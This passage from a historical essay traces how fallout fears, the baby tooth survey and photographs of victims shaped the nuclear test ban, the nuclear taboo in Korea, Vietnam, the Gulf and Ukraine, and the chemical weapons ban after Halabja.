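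The islanders also had a medical record, because within a week of the explosion the military had set up Project 4.1, a study of how human beings respond to fallout. The head of the health division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote that luck had produced "unusually good results on humans at Rongelap". Some Marshallese leaders have since argued that the exposure was a planned experiment, citing a planning document dated November 1953 that lists the project. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that officials added the entry to the old document in April 1954, which fits the other planning papers, since none of them mentions such a study. The grievance remains, as they acknowledge, because researchers went on examining the islanders for decades and produced 54 publications in the first 15 years.

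The fishermen and the islanders therefore differed mostly in who saw the evidence. The fishermen came home to a sovereign country with a free press, anxious fish buyers and a government that Washington wanted as an ally. The islanders lived under the administration that had injured them, and pictures of their burns appeared in medical reports. Japan received $2 million in January 1955, ten months after the test. According to the National Security Archive, Marshallese victims of Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s. More than half a century later, the treaty banning nuclear weapons required its members to help people harmed by tests.

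### How strontium-90 reaches a child

The fishermen and the islanders had visible injuries, but most people exposed to fallout in the 1950s never did, and much of their fear was about strontium-90.

Strontium-90 is one of the fragments left when an atom of uranium or plutonium splits. A large nuclear explosion lifts it into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the world, and it comes down over the following months and years, mostly in rain. It settles on grass and soil, cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium passes into their milk. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so a child's body builds it into bones and teeth. There it gives off radiation close to the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and this raises the chance of bone cancer or leukaemia years later.

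Strontium-90 also lasts a long time. Its half-life is about 29 years, so a quarter is left after 58 years and about a tenth after 96. The body slowly renews bone and removes some strontium with it, but the crown of a tooth does not renew, so it keeps a permanent record of what the child was eating when the tooth formed.

Harold Rosenthal, a biochemist at Washington University in St Louis, worked out how to read that record. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the concentration in a tooth was simply proportional to the concentration in milk:

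*C*(tooth) = *K* × *C*(milk)

Both concentrations are in picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. A picocurie is an amount in which about two atoms decay each minute. For bottle-fed children, *K* was 0.63 for the front baby teeth and 0.77 for the second molars, so milk at 10 picocuries would give a second molar at 7.7. *K* is lower for the front teeth because about a third of the crown forms before birth, when the mother's body filters out most of the strontium, whereas almost all of the molar forms after birth. Researchers can also use the equation in reverse, to estimate from a tooth how contaminated the milk was in a year when nobody measured it.

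### Three hundred thousand teeth

Writing in *Nature* in 1958, the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an international census of baby teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information in St Louis took up his idea that December. Scientists, doctors, clergy and civic leaders had formed the committee earlier that year, after a federal report suggested that their region was a "hot spot" for radioactivity. More than half of the founding members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

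Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. Female volunteers ran "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. Each child who gave a tooth received a certificate and a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The dental school at Washington University in St. Louis analysed the teeth with a $197,454 grant from the federal government, which was also testing nuclear bombs. The university's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* stresses that the committee never took an official position for or against testing, though many members opposed it. The survey collected about 300,000 teeth in total.

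Reiss's *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, published in *Science* in 1961, reported the first results, drawing on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. It established that teeth and bones forming in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Researchers could therefore estimate the strontium-90 in living children's bones from their lost baby teeth.

Strontium-90 levels in children's teeth rose steeply. Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* summarises the early St Louis figures as 0.18 picocuries per gram of calcium for children born in 1949 and 2.56 for those born in 1957. Rosenthal reports a peak of 10.6 in the front teeth around the end of 1963. Finland had never tested a bomb, but levels in the Helsinki teeth rose similarly, reaching 6.8 for children born in 1963.

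Popular accounts give the increase as thirtyfold, fiftyfold or a hundredfold. The figure varies partly because the starting level was close to zero, so a slightly earlier starting year produces a much larger multiple. The survey showed that fallout had entered children's bodies, but none of these figures measures illness. Years after the test ban, Rosenthal wrote that nobody knew what biological effects such levels would have.

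### A danger without patients

Scientists disagreed about how much harm fallout would do. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, in which more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries warned that every test would further damage human health and increase the number of children born with serious defects. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, answered that the risk to any one person was trivial, comparable to being an ounce overweight.

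Both could have been right. Suppose fallout gave each of the three billion people then alive an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. No sensible person would worry about their own risk, yet 3,000 people would die. Nobody could identify them, because their cancers would look like everyone else's. Pauling was asking people to care about victims who could not testify, because even they would not know that fallout had caused their cancers.

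Milk and teeth made the argument easier to follow, because parents who could not judge an estimate of genetic damage knew how much milk their children drank. In April 1962 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American campaign group, bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. It showed Benjamin Spock, whose baby-care manual was in millions of homes, frowning down at a small girl, with the headline "Dr. Spock is worried".

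The girl in the Spock advertisement was healthy, so her picture did not prove harm in the way that the photograph of Sumiteru Taniguchi's burned back did. The advertisement relied on parents seeing her and thinking of their own children, and on Spock's authority. The tooth survey supplied proof of exposure, but neither it nor the advertisement identified a single casualty.

### Why a treaty in 1963?

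Fallout put testing on the diplomatic agenda within weeks of Bravo, when Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt on 30 April 1954, and Admiral Radford reported their view that any political benefit would be brief and the military harm lasting. Tannenwald, however, quotes Eisenhower telling advisers in August 1958 that the new weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn.

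Eisenhower had no reason to flatter the protesters in private, so their pressure probably helped bring about his testing moratorium. The baby tooth survey cannot have contributed, because it began in December 1958, after the moratorium had started, and its laboratory did not open until 1961. The Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably did contribute, but it dates the moratorium to 1959.

The moratorium also shows that public concern could not guarantee an end to testing. People were still worried about fallout when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk reached its highest monthly level in June 1963, largely because of the tests of 1961 and 1962.

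Something else must explain why the two governments that resumed testing in 1961 agreed to stop most of it in 1963. The obvious candidate is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war. Tannenwald says the crisis helped both sides see that neither could make itself safe alone, and that the growing stalemate between them made arms control more attractive. Each gave up relatively little by signing the treaty, because it had just completed a large series of tests. Both could also hope the treaty would hinder newcomers, though France and China refused to sign.

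But the crisis doesn't explain why they chose to restrict testing. Concern about fallout is a more plausible explanation. Announcing the agreement in July 1963, President Kennedy spoke of children and grandchildren with "cancer in their bones", which History News Network takes as a sign of the uproar's influence. He conceded that the number of victims might seem statistically small, but said that even one malformed baby should concern everyone. Still, fallout was only the second of his four arguments for the treaty. The first was that it could reduce tension with the Soviet Union.

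Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all tests, but instruments at the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the problem by prohibiting tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. Those tests also spread most of the fallout. Public fear and the limits of verification therefore both favored the same treaty, and its terms alone cannot show which mattered more.

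Louise Reiss's husband Eric, a professor of medicine, presented the tooth results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. By then the three governments had negotiated it. His testimony may have helped win votes for ratification, but claims that the survey led to the treaty go too far. Most likely, a decade of alarm about fallout made leaders want to be seen achieving a test ban, and the missile crisis gave them a reason to settle for a partial ban they could verify. Without the alarm, they might well have marked the end of the crisis with some other agreement.

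### What the ban left alone

Strontium-90 in St Louis baby teeth fell by half within four years of the treaty. In milk it dropped until 1967, then levelled off at about 9 picocuries. Rosenthal concluded that new strontium must still be entering the environment, since radioactive decay alone should have lowered the level in milk faster. France and China continued to test in the open air, and China did so until 1980.

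The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests underground, after the 1963 test ban treaty, and the world's arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. Tannenwald argues that the treaty still strengthened the taboo by confirming the special status of nuclear weapons, because states had never before banned the testing of a weapon. In the mid-1950s, when the fallout scare started, American polls had begun to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first. That timing suggests that fear of the tests spread to the weapons, though the Soviet Union was building hydrogen bombs in the same years, which gave Americans new reasons to fear retaliation.

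The treaty removed the St Louis committee's most immediate problem. The committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution. Its members had organised because nuclear testing was contaminating their children's milk, and weapons stored in silos did not do that.

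## Decisions not to use the bomb: Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf and Ukraine

Fear of fallout helped produce a treaty on testing, but a president choosing weapons during a war faces different pressures. In Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, the United States fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation cannot explain why its leaders did not use the bomb.

In her 1999 article on the taboo, Tannenwald sets out what officials would have discussed if only material considerations counted, and what they would have discussed if a taboo was operating. In the first case, they would have talked about whether the bomb would work, how many bombs they could spare and whether the war might spread. In the second, they would also have talked about a prohibition. An official who feared losing allies was treating other people's horror as a drawback, while one who said that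 his country just didn't do such things had absorbed the prohibition himself. Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few officials with doubts about using the bomb. As a taboo grew, the burden should have shifted to anyone who wanted to use it.

### Korea

In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and drove back the American-led United Nations forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had military reasons not to use atomic bombs. They had too few bombs to risk any outside Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and worried that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

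Diplomats objected because of how other countries would react. The historians Burr and Kimball quote a memo in which John Emmerson, a State Department planner, predicted that using another atomic bomb on an Asian population would cause revulsion across the continent. An official in the department's Far East bureau called the bomb "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought using it would damage America's reputation even if its military effect was the same as that of ordinary bombs. When Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. Officials from developing countries suggested that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

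These officials therefore saw Hiroshima mainly as a political problem. They worried more about Asian governments remembering that the victims had been Asian than about what the bomb had done to them.

Truman's own aversion went further. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely damaged it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. But Truman and his advisers did discuss atomic weapons on and off for a year, and in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway received authority to use them if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, overstated Truman's restraint when he later claimed that Truman "never spent an instant" thinking about nuclear war against China.

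The military objections are also harder to judge than they look. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told American commanders that Korea offered many large targets, but that their troops had no training in nuclear warfare. An exercise that autumn confirmed that it was hard to find massed enemy soldiers in time to bomb them. Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to see targets for it than those who opposed its use. She suggests that Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed preparations for battlefield use, so the taboo may have contributed to the practical obstacles too. This is possible, but armies usually need years to learn how to use a new weapon.

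By 1953 the United States was no longer short of bombs. Its stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187, and President Eisenhower thought nuclear weapons would be cheaper than conventional ones. Seven times that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them. On 31 March Secretary of State Dulles told the council that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

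Dulles's remarks are some of the best evidence that public horror at the bomb reached the people deciding whether to use it. He was speaking in secret to colleagues and wanted to use the weapon, so he had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy. This makes it less likely that he was citing public opinion to justify a choice made on military grounds.

Eisenhower was prepared to override this obstacle. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and expose them to the bombs. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War* describes a *Life* article of January 1956 in which Dulles claimed that a nuclear warning to Beijing had probably worked. Tannenwald thinks China settled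 for its own reasons. In her view the taboo gained time by discouraging casual use of the bomb, but nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had collapsed.

The Korean evidence partly separates the two explanations. Officials talked far more about world opinion than about Soviet retaliation, which we would not expect if deterrence explained their restraint. But world opinion only counted against using the bomb and did not rule it out. Eisenhower later changed his mind. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, he told the British foreign secretary that using nuclear weapons crossed "a completely different line". Burr and Kimball date the change to the years when Soviet nuclear forces were growing, so deterrence may explain part of it.

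### Vietnam

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered "very little, if at all". There were ports, bridges, railways and airfields to hit, and he thought that striking them with small nuclear weapons might have killed fewer people than the war did.

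*Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) reports that proposals to use the bomb came mostly from soldiers. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs wrote that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention. In February 1965 Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson to use nuclear weapons if China entered the war and to ignore the "gentleman's agreement" that had restrained Eisenhower in Korea. In May 1967 the Chiefs raised the possibility of nuclear strikes in southern China.

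George Ball, the under-secretary of state, made the fullest political case against using nuclear weapons in October 1964. He predicted a shock "among the nonwhite nations on every continent" and argued that an American attack would free the Soviet Union from the inhibitions imposed by world opinion. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese nationalist leader in Taiwan, told Rusk that nuclear war in Asia would be wrong. Rusk was impressed, although Chiang had a practical reason to object, since a Chinese counterattack would probably have hit Taiwan.

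Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, seems to have absorbed the prohibition himself. At a meeting in November 1964 he said he could not imagine a case for considering nuclear weapons. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use them, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald doubts that world opinion played no part, given how much it affected the rest of the war. McNamara was also less consistent at the time than he later recalled. In April 1965 he told reporters, not for attribution, that inhibitions on using nuclear weapons were "NOT overwhelming", then backed away after newspapers printed his remarks. He was probably bluffing to frighten Hanoi.

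Fear of escalation was stronger than Bundy's remark implies. Ball thought the Soviet Union would have to respond if America used nuclear weapons against China, and Rusk brought up the danger of a nuclear exchange in June 1964. But the same leaders accepted a real risk of war with China when they bombed North Vietnam, and they were much less willing even to study the nuclear option.

Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, informally tested this reluctance in 1965 by describing a series of imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One was a giant cannon that would use a nuclear explosion to fire conventional explosives hundreds of miles. The nuclear explosion could take place in the United States, and the enemy would face only conventional bombardment. The planners still opposed it unanimously. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion "in anger",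 wherever it happened and whatever its effects.

Neither deterrence nor concern for victims easily explains that reaction. The reaction fits a taboo, but it also fits Schelling's idea that people defend the line between nuclear and conventional weapons because it is so clear. The story comes from Cohen's own memoir, and his listeners were planners who could not order an attack.

A year later four scientists argued against using the bomb on purely military grounds. They belonged to the JASONs, a group of academics who advised the Pentagon, and one of them had heard an official suggest it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". They calculated that closing supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh trail would take 3,000 tactical nuclear weapons a year. The bombs could block forest paths with fallen trees, but the enemy could cut through the trees. If the Soviet Union or China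 supplied the other side with similar weapons, large, fixed American bases would be much more vulnerable than guerrilla camps.

The physicist Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later said that his objections were ethical and political. He and his colleagues chose military language because they expected the Pentagon to take it more seriously. Sceptics are right that officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but that also means a military argument may have started as moral revulsion. The report's influence is doubtful, since McNamara already agreed with its conclusion and could not remember reading it.

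By 1968, even planning for nuclear use needed a justification. Early that year, North Vietnamese troops besieged 6,000 American marines at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options there, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Rumours got out anyway and caused an outcry.

President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In September 1969 aides to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, drafted a plan to escalate the Vietnam War that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines to China and three mountain passes. Tannenwald writes that Nixon cancelled the operation after the huge protests of October 1969. Burr and Kimball place his decision at the start of that month, when the protests were scheduled but had not yet happened, and add that some of Kissinger's own aides had advised caution.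 In both accounts, public opinion worried Nixon. But the protesters were objecting to the war itself, and the plan also called for heavy conventional bombing, so his decision is better evidence for the power of the anti-war movement than for a special horror of nuclear weapons.

A White House tape from April 1972 bears more directly on the taboo. When Kissinger objected that bombing dikes on the Red River would kill large numbers of people, Nixon said he would rather use a nuclear bomb. Kissinger muttered that this would be "too much". Burr and Kimball think he meant that it would cross a line and provoke world condemnation and a Soviet and Chinese response, but two words are weak evidence for such a detailed interpretation. Nixon dropped the idea but raised it again on other occasions.

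### The Gulf War

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and its army was spread across a desert where a small bomb could have killed soldiers but few civilians. American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. But Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled telling the defense secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes." In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

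The taboo explanation predicts this sort of remark. But the case is a weak test, because the United States expected to win without the bomb and did. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional alternatives partly because decades of stigma had encouraged leaders to develop them. Her reply has some merit, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, because it treats the main rival explanation as a result of the taboo. Officials also had practical worries. An army planner said America would lose the "moral high ground", and nuclear threats might have broken up the coalition against Iraq.

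The Gulf War also shows that the stigma against nuclear weapons had become largely separate from concern about suffering. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose effects military officials compared to a small nuclear blast, and bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems. Many civilians later died from disease and from lack of food, clean water and medical care. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo can make other kinds of destruction look acceptable by comparison.

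### A norm that collapsed

Governments have abandoned a similar restraint before. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians from the air, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft devastated Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany at first mostly avoided each other's cities. After the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain allowed attacks on industry in the Ruhr. An official study in 1941 found that only about a third of the British crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the government ordered its bomber crews to target the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. By 1945 American aircraft were burning Japanese cities, and hardly anyone in Washington saw the atomic bomb as a moral break.

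In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) use this history to ask whether moral or strategic reasoning sustains the nuclear norm. They conclude that the norm is much more fragile than most analysts think.

Unlike the nuclear norm, the rule against bombing civilians was easy to erode in small steps, because a raid on a factory could hit the houses beside it and each side could blame the other for going first. Poor aim cannot turn a conventional raid into a nuclear attack, and the nuclear norm has had eighty years to become established. But the restraint on bombing cities gave way when governments believed they were fighting for survival. No American government believed that in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf, so those wars provide little evidence of what a desperate nuclear power would do.

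### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 again set a nuclear state against one without the bomb. Within days President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September, with his army in retreat, he promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he was not bluffing. He then annexed four Ukrainian regions and remarked that the United States had created a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He was suggesting that someone could use the weapon again, although survivors cite the same bombings as the reason no one should.

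Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, warned of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons. India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart in October that neither side should resort to them. In November President Xi Jinping of China publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and the G20 group of large economies, which includes Russia, declared both "inadmissible". Russia needed Chinese and Indian trade to withstand Western sanctions, so even a leader with no aversion to the bomb had reason to care about their objections.

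This resembles Dulles's problem in 1953, except that historians have no minutes of Putin's meetings. American military threats, Chinese and Indian objections and doubts about the bomb's usefulness on a long front all gave Russia reasons not to use it. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) argues that Russia's threats have made nuclear use easier to discuss, but that its restraint under severe strain suggests the taboo and deterrence still work. The worry about loose talk is reasonable, but the reassurance is weaker, because restraint alone cannot show whether the taboo or deterrence is working, or whether Russia ever came close to using the bomb. The essay also treats President Trump's October 2025 announcement that America would resume nuclear testing as a sign that the taboo is eroding, though testing a weapon is different from attacking with one.

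### If someone broke it

In 1964 Ball feared that using one American bomb would make nuclear weapons legitimate for everybody. The JASON scientists worried that American use would set an example for guerrillas, who could do more damage to American forces with nuclear weapons than those forces could do to them. A small strike that won a battle and killed few civilians might be the most dangerous precedent, because other governments could conclude that the warnings about nuclear weapons had been exaggerated. A strike that caused mass death could instead renew the horror of 1945.

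Much would depend on the response to a nuclear attack. Nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence by showing that an attacker suffers terribly. But it would also undermine the taboo by confirming that nuclear weapons are an acceptable answer to some problems. Defenders of the taboo therefore have reason to prefer conventional military force, sanctions and diplomatic isolation, but these would have to hurt the attacker enough to deter others. If the attacker kept the territory it had gained and its trading partners soon came back, other states would learn that they could break the taboo without suffering much for it.

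## Halabja: photographs of gassed civilians and the chemical weapons ban

No state has broken the nuclear taboo, but several have broken the older prohibition on poison gas. In the best-known case, at Halabja in 1988, photographers recorded what the gas had done to civilians. Five years later, most governments signed a treaty banning chemical weapons.

Halabja is a Kurdish town in north-eastern Iraq, a few miles from the Iranian border. In March 1988, in the last months of the Iran–Iraq War, Kurdish guerrillas fighting Saddam Hussein's government captured it with the help of Iranian troops. Human Rights Watch's *First Anfal*, which draws on interviews with survivors, describes how Iraqi aircraft bombed the town for hours on 16 March and drove families into air-raid shelters. At about three in the afternoon, people in the shelters noticed a smell that many compared to sweet apples. The gases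 were heavier than air, so they collected in the shelters. Survivors came out at dusk into streets littered with bodies, and many children died that night on the way to Iran. The survivors' symptoms were consistent with mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and a nerve agent such as sarin, which can stop a person breathing within minutes.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but the number most often quoted is 5,000. Shorsh Resool, a Kurdish researcher, collected 3,200 names, which makes lower figures unlikely. According to an Agence France-Presse chronology on the website SpaceWar, a French medical team estimated 2,000 to 3,000 deaths and a Belgian toxicologist estimated 3,800. Iran claimed more than 5,500, and some newspapers later printed figures as high as 7,000.

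### Photographers in an occupied town

In Hiroshima and on Rongelap, the government that had caused the harm soon controlled access to the victims, but in Halabja, Iraq's enemy Iran controlled it. Iran held the town until July, and within days of the attack it brought in journalists from Tehran, including foreigners. KGNA's *Chemical Attack Halabja 1988* counts 25 journalists and photographers who recorded the aftermath. Tate's *Kaveh Golestan* credits the first pictures to Golestan, an Iranian photojournalist. According to Radio Farda, he described the scene as "life frozen", like a film that suddenly stops on one frame. Kurdistan Chronicle's *The Photographer who Witnessed Halabja’s Horror* describes Ezzat Shafiq as the only Kurd from the town to photograph the dead. He worked with a poor camera until the gas damaged his health.

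The pictures showed people who were clearly civilians, mostly women, children and old people, lying in the streets where they had fallen. More than one photographer took pictures of Omer Khawar, who died on the ground outside a house with a baby in his arms.

Iraq had been gassing Kurdish villages for almost a year before Halabja. The indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival notes that Halabja was the largest of these attacks, and the first for which Iranian officials made an all-out effort to attract the media. In April 1987 an attack on the villages of Balisan and Sheikh Wasan led to at least 225 deaths, including two busloads of men and boys who disappeared in custody. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *Thinking of Halabja Today* (Arms Control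 Law, 2013), the chemical weapons specialist Jean-Pascal Zanders recalls that the international press barely noticed.

Photographs probably account for part of the difference in attention. But on the lowest estimates, Halabja also killed at least ten times as many people as either earlier attack, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the photographs from that of the death toll.

### What the photographs could not prove

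The photographs showed that civilians had died, but not whose gas had killed them. United Nations experts could have helped establish this, but they could not enter Halabja, which was Iraqi territory, without Iraq's permission. They had to rely on victims in Iranian hospitals.

On 23 March a State Department spokesman, Charles Redman, said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons but that "Iran may also have used chemical artillery shells". The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, published on Zanders's research website, disputes the claim about Iran. Also on 23 March, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a cable attributing most of the deaths to cyanogen chloride, a gas that Iraq had reportedly never used and in which Iran had shown interest. Visiting doctors had suspected cyanide because some victims had blue cheeks and nails.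 Iran had also shown reporters what it claimed were the remains of an Iraqi cyanide container, which helped support the case against Iran.

But a heavy dose of sarin can also turn people blue, and tabun, another nerve agent that Iraq used, can release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down. Iran would have needed rocket batteries, large stocks of cyanide near the front and troops trained to use them to kill thousands this way, and there is hardly any evidence that it had these. Survivors told Human Rights Watch that the planes flew low enough for people to read their Iraqi markings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Kurds found a telex from Iraqi military intelligence in a government building. It complained that a video showing "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja" was on sale. Wilson Center's *Part III. We Attacked Them with Chemical Weapons and They Attacked Us* finds no attempt to blame Iran for Halabja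 in nearly 300 pages of captured Iraqi records.

The accusation suited Washington, which was helping Iraq because it did not want Iran to win the war. According to The Trench, American officials said at the time that the finding undercut the propaganda advantage Iran was seeking. In 2003 Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, visited Halabja and said that the Reagan administration had strongly condemned the attack. The Nation's *An Inconvenient Truth* contrasts his claim with American diplomats' actions in 1988. By the time of Powell's visit, the United States had invaded Iraq, and the deaths at Halabja helped its case for war.

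### "Both sides"

The UN Security Council responded on 9 May 1988, nearly eight weeks after the attack, with *Resolution 612 (1988)*. The Council "vigorously" condemned the continued use of chemical weapons in the war, without saying who had used them, and said that it "expects both sides to refrain" in future. It also asked all states to control exports of the relevant chemicals to Iran and Iraq. Human Rights Watch's *Why Iran Should Put Its Foot Down Over Syria Chemical Attacks* (2017) says that the resolution's wording added to many Iranians' distrust of the international community.

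Reports that Iraq was gassing Iranian soldiers began in 1982, six years before Halabja, and UN experts confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984. Iraq later declared that it used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *Part I. We Attacked Them with Chemical Weapons and They Attacked Us*. An Iranian doctor's estimate implies that the gas killed about 5,000 Iranians in all, roughly the usual figure for deaths at Halabja alone. Governments expressed outrage and restricted some exports, but refused to sell Iran gas masks and decontamination equipment. A former Dutch delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva commented under Zanders's essay that Iran had kept the delegates well informed, but that loyalty to the United States had prevented his country from seriously condemning the attacks.

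People outside Iran had also seen gassed Iranians, because from 1984 Iran flew wounded soldiers to European hospitals, where reporters could photograph their burns. The victims were soldiers of a government that had held American diplomats hostage and called for revolutions across the Gulf. A few weeks after Halabja, Zanders visited a Brussels hospital with members of the local Kurdish community. They had surrounded a five-year-old Kurdish boy with expensive toys, but pulled Zanders away from a dying Iranian soldier who had probably fought on the Kurds' side. Even people who know a weapon well and hate it may not be moved by the suffering of everyone it harms.

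The photographs did not stop Iraq either. Human Rights Watch lists 40 documented chemical attacks or series of attacks on Iraqi Kurds, and 27 of them began after Halabja. On 3 May, six days before the Security Council voted, gas killed at least 154 people in the village of Goktapa. On the morning of 25 August, Iraqi aircraft bombed more than 30 villages with gas. Hiltermann, who wrote the standard history of the Halabja attack, stresses in *Halabja and Khan Sheikhoun* that Iraq had already gone unpunished for five years of escalating chemical warfare.

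The Council adopted stronger language on 26 August, six days after a ceasefire ended the Iran–Iraq War. In *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)*, it noted that the use of gas against Iranians had become more frequent and promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. By then governments no longer needed to protect Iraq from defeat. The timing suggests that the end of the war did more to free them to speak out than the pictures had five months earlier.

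### An older stigma

Disgust at poison gas long predated 1988. The political scientist Richard Price traces it to the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such shells yet, so the delegates had no victims to consider. They drew on a much older contempt for poison as a treacherous weapon used by people too weak to fight openly.

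The agreement failed in the First World War. Germany released chlorine from cylinders near the Belgian town of Ypres in April 1915, and the other main armies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again prohibited the use of gas in war, but states could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s. In the Second World War, the European powers held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

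Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation is not enough to explain that restraint, for gas or for nuclear weapons. It does not explain, for example, why governments treated gas as a separate kind of weapon in the first place, when high explosives also killed people horribly and in much greater numbers. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that even violations can help maintain the norm, because states that used gas usually would not admit it, and so treated it as shameful. Iraqi officials did this when they told their own citizens that Iran had gassed Halabja. Such denials still do little to protect the people being gassed.

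Price also thinks the public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. This helps explain the force of the Halabja photographs, which reminded viewers why they already believed gas was a forbidden weapon. American officials in 1945 had feared a similar effect if people compared radiation with poison gas. The gas stigma also had a less admirable side. Price notes in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* that gas became known as the "poor man's bomb", and powerful states could condemn it while keeping more destructive weapons.

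### From Geneva to the convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy their stocks under international inspection. Diplomats in Geneva were working on it long before Halabja. The United States presented a full draft in 1984, and in August 1987, seven months before the attack, the Soviet Union accepted that inspectors could demand to visit any suspect site. Without that concession, governments would have had little prospect of a treaty they could verify.

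Iran took Halabja straight to the negotiators. The Trench takes Iran's casualty figures from the record of a meeting of the Geneva conference on 22 March, six days after the attack. But a treaty was still five years away, and much happened in between:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1988 | President Reagan proposes an international conference to uphold the Geneva Protocol |
| January 1989 | 149 states meet in Paris, reaffirm the Protocol and call for a quick end to the Geneva talks |
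| June 1990 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop production and destroy most of their stocks |
| January–February 1991 | Coalition troops fight Iraq in fear of a chemical attack, which does not come |
| May 1991 | President George H. W. Bush gives up the American demand to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with it |
| January 1993 | Governments begin signing the convention in Paris |
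| April 1997 | The convention enters into force |

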